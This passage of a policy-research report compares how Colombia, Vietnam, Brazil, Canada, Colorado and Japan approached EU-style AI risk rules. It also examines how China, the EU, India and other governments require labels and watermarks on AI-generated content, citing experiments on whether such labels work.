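Colombia's science and technology ministers introduced an AI bill in May 2025. Análisis Urbano reported that they wanted AI to serve human beings and Colombia to become a regional leader in AI. A July version had the same emphasis on ethics and responsibility, but also had the words "competitive" and "innovative" in its title. The science ministry's *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (Minciencias, 2025) says the bill would manage risks, guarantee rights and strengthen the country's scientific and technological capacity.

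El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas* describes the ministry's approach to risk as inspired by the EU's AI Act. The bill also had Colombian priorities, including a section on schools and a plan for workers whose jobs AI might change. In December 2025 it received a favourable committee report, Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025).

Colombia's current proposal, Bill 025 of 2026, is before the House of Representatives. The Historic Pact's congressional caucus introduced it shortly before the party left office in August. The bill covers developers, providers and deployers. For systems that may significantly affect fundamental rights, it requires risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, with sanctions for violations.

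Daniel Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that Colombia needs AI rules but calls this approach "regulatory mimicry". Arias Rivera argues that the EU can enforce its Act because it has expert authorities, money and a market of hundreds of millions of people. Colombia can copy the duties but not those institutions, so the burden may fall on local companies that use foreign AI, while the foreign developers who control the technology carry on as before.

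Arias Rivera also accuses the outgoing party of neglecting AI during its four years in government. That is a little unfair, given the 2025 bills, but the party did leave office without passing a law, and its latest bill now depends on a Congress it can no longer influence through the presidency.

### Duties without the capacity to enforce them

Suppose a lender in Bogotá screens loan applications with a foreign company's model, and the law requires the lender to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights. The lender cannot inspect the training data, the model's design or the developer's internal tests unless the developer supplies them. If the developer refuses, the lender can either stop using the model or submit an assessment that is mostly guesswork.

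The lender could still test the model by sending it 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. If the model approved 620 of the men and 560 of the women, the lender would have found a gap of six percentage points without seeing the code. It could then stop using the model for final decisions or have staff review the refusals, but it could not find the cause or correct the model itself. Arias Rivera's objection is therefore stronger against duties to document how a model works than against duties to test what it does.

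Bill 025, like the EU's law, gives duties to AI developers and providers as well as deployers. But Colombia might not be able to make a foreign developer comply. A company that ignores the EU's rules risks fines and the loss of a very large market, but it might decide that access to Colombia doesn't justify the paperwork. If so, Colombia could enforce the duties only against local deployers.

Vietnam partly addresses this. A foreign provider of high-risk AI must have a legal contact in the country, and one whose system needs outside certification must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. But under the compensation rule, a Vietnamese hospital that uses a faulty foreign system pays the patient first, and its chance of recovering the money depends on its contract with a company that may be far larger.

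Enforcement also requires officials to know which systems the rules cover. Articles 8 to 14 of Vietnam's law, which include those on tiers, labels, incident reports and high-risk duties, each leave details to the government. The law also sets no maximum fines. Trần Thanh Mẫn defended this kind of flexibility with the advice to "build, review, upgrade, and learn as we go". That is a reasonable plan if the ministry collects evidence about incidents and compliance, and the law gives it a reporting portal. But until the government settles the details, companies have to prepare for duties whose extent they do not know.

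Article 5 of Colombia's bill sets general criteria for risk but lets the national AI authority update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation. Article 7 makes the science ministry that authority. Arias Rivera worries that this leaves the executive too much discretion over fundamental rights. The concern partly applies to the EU, where the Commission can amend the list, but the EU's legislature wrote the original. Vietnam gives the executive the most discretion, since its prime minister decides the whole list.

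Brazil's government has proposed a bill, separate from Bill 2338, to create the national system that would regulate and supervise AI, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios. If Congress passed only Bill 2338, Brazil would have detailed duties without a fully established regulator to enforce them. The electoral court, by contrast, already had authority over campaigns before it made demands about AI.

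### How the three countries fare on the five tests

| Test | Vietnam | Brazil | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Law came before the EU's high-risk duties applied | Senate vote came before any EU duty applied | Bills came after the first EU bans but before the high-risk duties |
| Source | Unnamed foreign laws; deepfakes; competitiveness | Discrimination in Brazil; innovation | Rights, innovation and regional leadership |
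| Text | Close match in the definition and labels; no list of uses | EU-style tiers and oversight; own rule on payment for copyright | EU-style duties; own plans for schools and workers in 2025 |
| Exposure | Hope of mutual recognition, but no EU condition in the stated reasons | No EU condition in the stated reasons | No EU condition in the stated reasons |
| Reversal | Passed the law three weeks after the Commission proposed a delay | Postponed its vote for domestic reasons | New bill around the time the EU adopted its delay |

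Vietnam, Brazil and Colombia all acted too early to have learned from the results of the EU's high-risk duties. The reversal test is harder to interpret. Vietnam gave AI systems already on the market until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. These grace periods resemble the EU's caution, but ordinary concern for business would also have led to them. Colombia's legislators continued with EU-style duties while the EU was postponing its own. They may have believed in the duties, or they may have cared more about having the law than about whether anyone could apply it.

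Vietnam's drafters almost certainly (around 95%) worked from the EU's text. Imitation is also the most likely main reason Vietnam adopted risk tiers (perhaps 65%), and the main alternative is the hope of trade benefits. Imitation is about as likely to be the main reason in Colombia, because ministers there wanted regional leadership, which is a status motive, but the evidence about Bill 025 itself is thinner and comes mainly from a critic.

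Brazil imitated the least of the three countries. Its legislators probably took the risk tiers from Europe, but they adapted them to a danger that Brazilian groups had described in terms specific to Brazil, and then spent years negotiating the result. Imitation and learning about risk both seem to have mattered, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

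## Canada, Colorado and Japan: laws dropped, cut back or kept light

Lawmakers in South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil and Colombia could all read the EU's risk tiers before they wrote their own, but so could governments that refused risk tiers, so access to the EU's text doesn't show that it made a difference. Suppose ten countries with risk tiers all sent officials to Brussels while drafting their laws. The visits explain almost nothing if nine out of ten countries without risk tiers also sent officials, but they might explain a great deal if only one did. A researcher who studied only the adopters could not tell which was true.

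Canada, Colorado and Japan provide the missing comparison. Canada's government proposed an AI law that Parliament never passed. Colorado enacted one but replaced it before it took effect. Japan chose a law without penalties from the start.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias. But it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a company selling a CV-ranking program could not tell from the bill whether these duties applied to it.

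The privacy lawyer Barry Sookman told a House of Commons committee that the bill gave a cabinet minister so much power that it was "an affront to Parliament", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* (2023). Others objected to how the government had prepared it. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* reports that AIDA's inclusion in a privacy bill surprised many, and that there was no significant consultation with industry or civil society beforehand. Some witnesses wanted a stronger law. One, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, said that self-regulation was failing the workers who collect and label training data, and called for mandatory disclosure.

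Innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne sent the committee a full set of amendments in November 2023. His letter (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023) lists "international alignment" among their aims, alongside clearer duties for each company in the supply chain and new duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments named seven classes of high-impact use, including employment, biometrics, health care and the moderation of online content. Most of these overlap with the EU's high-risk areas, but content moderation does not, so Canada was not simply copying the EU.

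Champagne argued that delay could leave AI "unregulated in Canada for many more years", as Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) reported. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, agreed that the amendments clarified the government's intentions but still found problems with them. Even after the amendments, members of Parliament debated whether to separate AIDA from the privacy bill.

On 6 January 2025 the governor general prorogued Parliament, ending its session, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends every pending bill, as Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains, and a government that wants to revive one has to start again from first reading. AIDA therefore lapsed along with bills unrelated to AI, and no vote rejected its approach. The objections probably contributed indirectly, because the bill had been in committee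 since April 2023 and a less contested one might have become law in those twenty months.

The next prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. In June, Solomon said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. The government consulted the public on a new national AI strategy in October. A Senate committee has also opened a study of AI's effects on the country, covering privacy, safety and control over data.

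Some critics had recommended a different model. In a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank in Ottawa, Sookman (2024) advised Canada to wait and follow "powerful and influential trading partners" such as the United States and the United Kingdom. If Canada had rejected EU-style rules only to follow those countries, it would have been imitating others just as much as if it had adopted the rules.

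### What Colorado enacted and what replaced it

Colorado's Senate Bill 205 covered AI used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Like the EU's AI Act, it imposed duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). But its closest model was American. The main sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, acknowledged the influence of a Connecticut bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, traced the text further back to model legislation written by an HR technology company.

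Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's bill on 17 May 2024, after the Connecticut bill it borrowed from had failed. The Connecticut bill never took effect, so it had produced no results. Its political trouble did not stop Polis from signing, although he attached a letter stating his reservations.

Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 it passed a replacement, Senate Bill 189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The example of a supermarket chain buying a CV-ranking program shows the changes most clearly.

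| Matter | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developer and supermarket take reasonable steps to prevent it | No new duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Assessing the program | Regular assessments of its risks | None; the developer documents its uses, training data and limits |
| Telling applicants | Notice, with detailed public disclosures | Clear notice when applicants encounter the program |
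| After a rejection | Explanation and a right of appeal | Description of the program's role within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review on request |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation | The same, but usually with 60 days to fix a violation first, until 2030 |

Most of the 2026 law's protections apply after something has gone wrong. If the program rejects an applicant because it misread a date, the applicant can have the date corrected and ask a person to review the decision. But the new law doesn't require anyone to look for small disadvantages that add up across many applicants, the kind of harm that worries Almada and Radu.

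Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026) reported that experts disagreed about how much Colorado lost. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called dropping the assessments "the wrong choice", because they can catch bias before it hurts anyone. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University thought that no one could remove bias from AI entirely and that transparency was the better remedy. No employer ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so we can learn very little from its repeal about whether the assessments would have worked.

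### Why Colorado retreated

Twenty-seven days after signing the law, Polis joined Rodriguez and attorney general Phil Weiser in promising to revise it, because local businesses had warned of "prohibitively high costs" and job losses. In a public letter (State of Colorado, 2024), they proposed a narrower definition of AI, less burden on small companies that only use it, and investigation after the fact instead of advance disclosure. The companies were forecasting costs they expected to pay themselves, and the letter contains no figures.

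The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, made up of legislators, companies and public-interest groups, then spent months on the law and heard from Google, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and many others. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorts the proposed changes by how likely the groups were to agree on them. It lists disputes over the duty to prevent discrimination and the exemption for small businesses under "firm disagreement". The report is a guide to negotiation and does not measure how the rules would affect applicants or borrowers.

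State agencies learned how workable the law was while preparing to comply. In 2024, legislative staff had assumed that it would not clearly apply to any existing state computer system. Software companies then added generative AI to ordinary office products, and agencies disagreed about which of these products the law covered. The courts' administration concluded that it covered a program that gives people on probation a risk score. It asked for seven full-time positions to comply and received half of one, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). Officials estimated that the law would cost the state $2.5 million to $6 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Colorado drew these lessons from its own preparations, so they are not a case of policy diffusion.

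Industry opposition is the best-documented cause. On a Sunday night in August 2025, legislators seemed to have a deal between consumer advocates and technology companies, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. The Colorado Sun (2025) quoted Representative Brianna Titone as saying that large technology companies "do not want any liability". Polis then moved the negotiations to a closed-door working group, which the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. Rodriguez privately tried to put impact assessments back into the group's text, but gave up because startups and venture capitalists objected and the deal might have fallen apart.

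Rodriguez told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the 2024 law could not survive the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). As the defeated sponsor, Rodriguez had a reason to blame lobbyists, but the account is credible because it fits the earlier events. The final bill still had wide support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses, of whom twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it. Supporters included both the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch and the technology industry's trade group.

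Rodriguez also blamed federal policy, saying President Donald Trump's administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's law, and Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported a threat to withhold federal money. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the law. A federal court then barred the attorney general from enforcing the law until the state had written its rules and the court had ruled, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026).

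The lawsuit came too late to explain what the new law contains. The working group had published its draft on 17 March, and legislators changed little except the period for fixing violations. The executive order could have influenced the draft, but California, Texas and Utah continued with their own AI rules despite it. Colorado would probably (about 75%) have cut its law back without federal pressure, because its leaders had promised to do so in 2024. The pressure may have made the cuts deeper and helped the bill pass within two weeks.

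Businesses kept objecting after they had won most of the argument. In October 2026 Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least another year to comply. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' costs. That criticism is fair after more than two years of argument about costs, and it applies equally to the legislators who had cited costs as a reason to retreat.

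### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* explains that the act is a "fundamental law", which in Japan sets basic policies and leaves the details to later measures. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the act includes no fines. If a hiring program treated women unfairly, officials could advise the employer to change it, but any penalty would have to come from another law, such as Japan's law on equal opportunity in employment. The main guideline under the act followed on 19 December 2025, according to Japan's AI safety institute (J-AISI, 2025).

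The government's main argument was economic. It wanted Japan to become the world's "most AI-friendly country" and worried that companies and the public were slow to use AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* notes that the Cabinet Office, in its summary of the act, compared private investment in AI in Japan with the much larger sums in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It also cited an index that ranked Japan twelfth in the world. These figures show that Japan was behind, but not that strict rules were the reason or that a light law would help it catch up.

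The EU's influence on Japan is harder to establish. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* discusses the February 2025 report of the government's study group alongside Europe's own move to reconsider its approach, including promises by Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to reduce bureaucracy. Japanese officials could read the EU's text and the complaints about it while they worked, so they may well have learned from its political difficulties. But the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025) attributes the bill to domestic concerns, namely Japan's slow progress with AI and public anxiety about it. A government that wanted investment could have made the same decision without learning anything from the EU.

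Japan has not ruled out stricter rules. The study group's summary, the AI Strategic Council's *Overviews of Interim Report*, recommends continuing to review the legal system to reduce future risks. This would let Japan learn from results later, including Europe's.

### What each government could have known

Dates rule out several of the influences that commentators have suggested.

| Decision | Possible influence | Could it have mattered? |
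|---|---|---|
| Colorado's leaders promise to revise the law, 13 June 2024 | Trump's executive order, December 2025 | No |
| Canada's bill dies, 6 January 2025 | European Commission proposes a delay, 19 November 2025 | No |
| Japan's study group reports, 4 February 2025 | First EU bans apply, 2 February 2025 | Not through their results |
| Japan's study group reports, 4 February 2025 | US vice-president JD Vance criticises EU rules in Paris, 11 February 2025 | No |
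| Colorado's working group publishes its draft, 17 March 2026 | European Commission proposes a delay, 19 November 2025 | Yes |
| Colorado's working group publishes its draft, 17 March 2026 | EU institutions agree on the delay, May 2026 | No |

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's May agreement among the concerns that led to Colorado's working group, but the agreement cannot have led to the group, which had finished its draft in March. The Commission's earlier proposal could have encouraged the group, but Colorado's leaders had started to retreat seventeen months before it.

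None of the three governments could have learned from the results of high-risk duties, because the EU's did not yet apply and Colorado's never took effect. Japan may have learned from another government's political difficulties. There is little sign of this in Colorado, where local businesses' complaints came first, or in the failure of Canada's bill.

The refusals also weaken common pressure as an explanation for risk tiers, because public worry about AI was widespread in places that rejected strict rules. The surveys behind Japan's bill found that many citizens thought regulation was necessary, and 74% of respondents to an American poll in March 2026 said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Domestic bargaining explains more. It added safeguards to South Korea's law. In Colorado, business groups could stop a deal in half a day, and the safeguards they disliked most were removed.

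## Labelling AI-generated content, from China to the EU and India

Labelling duties have spread further than risk tiers. China and India have no general AI law, but both require companies to label AI-generated content, as do the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and California. China's first binding rules took effect before the EU's, so the EU's example cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Visible notices and machine-readable marks

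A visible notice is something people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video or a spoken warning at the start of a recording. A machine-readable mark is information that software can detect but most people never notice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generators to put machine-readable marks in their output but, as IP Stars notes, does not expressly require that people be able to perceive them. Unless a separate duty to disclose applies, the mark informs only people who check for it.

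The two main kinds of machine-readable mark are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information attached to the file. It can include a digital signature that reveals tampering, but a screenshot does not copy it. A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, for example, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector recognises. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, calls for at least two methods in most cases because none is reliable enough alone.

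Text is harder to watermark. One well-known method randomly splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word and makes the model favour one of them. In ordinary text, about half the words come from the favoured halves. If 60% do in watermarked text, a 50-word text would have 30 favoured words instead of 25. Ordinary text would have at least 30 by chance about one time in ten. A 200-word text would have 120 instead of 100, and ordinary text would have at least 120 by chance only about once in 350 texts. It therefore makes sense for the code to exempt texts of under 200 tokens (words or parts of words) from watermarking.

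### One fake speech, from creation to reposting

Suppose someone uses a commercial generator to make a video of a politician announcing that an election has been postponed. They crop it and post it on a social network. Another user records it from the screen and posts the recording on a second network.

| Step | Visible notice | Metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Missing if the generator adds none | Missing if the generator adds none | Missing if the generator adds none |
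| Cropping | Lost if it was at the edge | Lost if the editing software drops it | Usually survives |
| First upload | Stays if it is still in the picture | Lost if the network strips it | Often survives compression, but only a matching detector can read it |
| Screen recording and reposting | Stays if it is still in the picture | Lost | May become too weak to detect |

Labelling can fail as early as the first upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's generator Sora and uploaded it, with its metadata, to eight social networks. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real.

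China's rules deal most directly with reposting. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires networks to check each file's metadata. If the metadata identifies a video as synthetic, the network adds a prominent notice. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the video synthetic, the network adds a notice that it may be synthetic. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the network finds other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected synthetic content. In the example, the screen recording has no metadata and the second user may well not declare it, so whether it gets a label depends on the network's detector.

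The Chinese measures also ban removing or forging labels, but they contain a large exception. A user can ask the generator's provider for a copy without a visible label. The user then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A dishonest user could request a copy and never label it, although the record would give the authorities a lead.

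The EU places duties at different points in the chain. The generator's provider must mark the video, and the deployer must disclose that it is a deepfake, but the Act does not count someone acting in a purely personal capacity as a deployer. Article 50 does not require the second network to check the video, although a separate EU law can require large platforms to reduce such risks.

India's rules, like China's, put much of the burden on social networks. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, large networks must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, verify the answer with technical tools before publication, and label whatever turns out to be synthetic. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) had urged the government to drop the verification duty because "AI detection is not an exact science".

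To take invented figures, suppose a network receives a million videos, 5% of them synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of genuine videos. The network would correctly label 45,000 synthetic videos and wrongly label 19,000 genuine ones. About three in ten labels would be false, and some could discredit real footage of a crime or a protest.

### The order in which governments acted

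| Rule | Adopted | In force | Visible notice | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep-synthesis provisions | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Where content could mislead the public | Required |
| China, labelling measures | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Detailed rules for each type of content | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Required for deepfakes | Enough for other content if a notice accompanies it |
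| India, amended IT rules | 10 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | Required for realistic audio and images | Required where technically feasible |
| Vietnam, AI law | December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Duty of deployers | Duty of providers |
| EU, Article 50 | 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Required for deepfakes and some text on public matters | Required for synthetic audio, images, video and text |
| California, AI Transparency Act | September 2024, amended October 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must offer it as an option | Required |

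China started even earlier than the table shows. Its rules on online audio and video, which took effect in January 2020, required people to label fake recordings made with deep learning. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 included a duty to disclose deepfakes, and China published its draft deep-synthesis provisions nine months later. But the proposal did not require providers to mark their output in machine-readable form. EU lawmakers added that duty during negotiations, and by the time they published the final text, a similar Chinese duty had been in force for well over a year.

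Based on dates alone, China and the EU could each have influenced the other, but neither acknowledges any influence. China's 2025 measures cite only Chinese laws and regulations, and Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes them as implementing labelling duties from China's existing rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. China's labelling rules therefore seem to come mainly from its own earlier regulation, just as the EU's risk tiers came from European product-safety law.

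California's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in October 2025 legislators moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. This probably reflects some coordination, because a company that sells a generator in both places can now prepare for both laws at once. The shared date does little to explain why California wanted the law, which its governor had signed a year earlier.

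India could draw on two published models, the EU's code and California's law. WITNESS, which had contributed to both, urged the government to follow them and made five recommendations on its draft. That draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) from India's IT ministry, MeitY, required a label covering at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of a recording. On a standard high-definition video, the label would be a band 108 pixels high across the full width. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates points out in *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* (2025) that the notice on a ten-minute recording would have to run for the whole first minute. The firm also found that the ministry had given no reason for the 10% figure.

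The final rules dropped the 10% requirement, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. They also narrowed the definition to audio and images that people could take for a real person or event, which leaves out ordinary text. Both changes are in line with what WITNESS wanted. But the ministry kept the automated checks and the clause that extends existing rules on unlawful information to synthetic content, both of which WITNESS had asked it to delete. India therefore adjusted its own design after consultation rather than switching to a foreign one. The result is closer to China's system than to Article 50 in that it relies on uploaders' declarations and networks' checks. This similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because both countries already regulated AI content largely through online services.

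### Whether deepfake scandals came first

China's best-known scandal over AI-generated content came too late to explain its labelling rules. The government published draft measures in September 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). Fake recordings of Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, spread during the October holiday and attracted more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The recordings may have added urgency before the final text in March 2025, but the measures list only general aims, such as protecting citizens' rights and the public interest.

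India is a clearer case of a government responding to harm. In November 2023 a fake video that put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body caused a national outcry. On 26 December the IT ministry sent networks an advisory on their duties. A minister cited it in a written reply to Parliament on deepfakes in February 2024. A further advisory that year told companies to label synthetic output, according to the Law School Policy Review (2025). In a note on its 2025 draft, the ministry referred to deepfakes used for misinformation, election interference and fraud. It gave no count of cases, but the order of events fits learning about risk.

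A scandal over sexual deepfakes on Telegram broke in South Korea in August 2024, four months before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The timing fits learning about risk, although lawmakers probably took much of the wording for the labelling duties from the EU.

The images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced in January 2026 offer a sharper test, because most of these labelling duties were already law. Users were turning ordinary photographs of women into sexual pictures. A label would not have helped much, because such an image humiliates the woman it depicts even when viewers know it is fake. Lee makes this point about South Korea, where the AI Basic Act would only have required a watermark and allowed a small fine for omitting it.

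Governments that acted after the Grok images mostly chose remedies other than labelling. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act had no ban on sexual deepfake tools, but Parliament and the member states both proposed one. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin research and campaign group, supported their proposals because existing EU law mainly dealt with how such images spread. The final ban covers generators built for this purpose, and general ones if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The EU does not name Grok among its reasons for the ban. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI-generated output, according to the figures in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

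India's October 2025 draft covered labels and networks' liability. The final rules, published a few weeks after the Grok images, also require providers of AI generators to act against unlawful content and give networks two hours to remove nude or sexual images after a complaint. The official summary doesn't mention Grok, so the connection is an inference from the dates and the subject. Still, India, like the EU, added stronger measures against a harm that labels could not address.

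### What labels do to readers

The EU's stated aim is to help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation" (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Experiments suggest that labels help people recognise AI content more reliably than they reduce that risk.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and gave the third no information about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did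 not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it.

With roughly 530 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two. The more important limit is that a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so readers had little reason to discount it. A fake video of a politician, by contrast, persuades by making people believe that something happened. The label "expert AI model" is also more flattering than "AI-generated".

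For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a news headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", and it applied equally to true and false headlines. Many readers assumed that AI had written the whole article with no human involved. Because such a label lowers trust in true and false content alike, it protects people only to the extent that AI content is less accurate than other content.

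The closest test of warning labels on deepfakes is *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky. In three experiments, participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Many participants who believed the warning still used the confession when judging whether the person was guilty. The samples were small, at most a few hundred people each, but the experiments measured the influence on viewers that labelling laws are meant to reduce.

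Incomplete labelling may also do harm. ITIF argues that labels and watermarks are fragile and give people a false sense of security. Research on fact-checking lends this some support. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, readers thought the false headlines without one were more credible than if no headlines had carried warnings. If the same holds for AI labels, the fake speech that lost its marks on the second network could be more convincing than if there were no labels.

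Watermarks can also fail when someone sets out to remove them. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo built *UnMarker* (2025), a program that strips watermarks from images without knowing how the generator added them. Even the most resistant watermark they tested remained detectable in only 43% of images. This result applies to deliberate attacks on still images. Watermarks survive ordinary compression and cropping much better, so they remain useful for identifying AI-generated videos reposted by the many people who aren't trying to hide anything.

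Most of these governments acted too early to use the research on persuasion. The EU, South Korea and California had all passed their laws before Gallegos and colleagues released their results in April 2025, and China had published its measures in March. Vietnam and India acted later, but their governments cited harms from deepfakes rather than evidence about labels. None of these governments published its own trial showing that labels reduce deception.

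The technical findings did have some influence. Besides asking for more than one kind of mark, the EU's code commits companies to testing their marks and offering a tool to detect them, as Munch describes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). This is learning about whether the policy is workable, but the experts who drafted the code had to take the labelling duty as given.

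### Reasons to label content anyway

A label can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's opinion. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, argued that a label lets people examine something knowing that it is "not masquerading as the truth", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. On this view, people have a right to know what they are looking at, much as they have a right to know that an article is an advertisement. Persuasion experiments cannot refute that view, though they can show whether people notice and understand the label.

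Fraud is a more practical reason for labelling. A finance department that receives a video of the company's director ordering a payment needs to know whether the video is real, and it could use a detection tool to find out. The EU's guidelines apply the same idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. An agent that contacts people has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). But a competent fraudster will use a generator that adds no marks, so a negative result from the detector proves very little, although a positive one is good evidence that a video is fake.

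Marks also help investigators trace content. China requires metadata to include the provider's name or code and a content number. Police could use these to trace a fake investment video to the service that produced it, and then to the customer. The same information could expose a dissident who makes a satirical video. WITNESS therefore wants marks to record how content was made without identifying who made it, and praises California's law for protecting personal information in this way. Tracing is a stronger argument for labelling in countries where courts limit what the authorities can do with the results.

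### Labelling and the five tests

| Test | Evidence | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | China acted before the EU; India's rules followed scandals at home; no government had evidence that labels reduce deception | Common pressure and learning about risk |
| Source | Governments cite deepfakes, fraud and misinformation; China's measures cite only Chinese law | Common pressure and learning about risk |
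| Text | Similar aims but different duties in China, the EU, India and California; close matches with the EU in South Korea and Vietnam | Common pressure for most, imitation for two |
| Exposure | Deepfake tools are available everywhere; no known trade condition required labels | Common pressure |
| Reversal | India changed its draft after objections; the EU gave older generators four more months but kept the duty | Learning about workability |

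Shared wording is sometimes weak evidence of copying. EU and Indian rules both limit marking duties to what is technically feasible, but lawyers use that phrase in many fields. The exception for artistic works in both the Korean and Vietnamese laws is much stronger evidence.

Common pressure and learning about risk are hard to separate here, and both may be at work, because a dozen governments could each respond independently to deepfake fraud at home. China is the best evidence of an independent response, since it acted early and has no evident reason to imitate Brussels.

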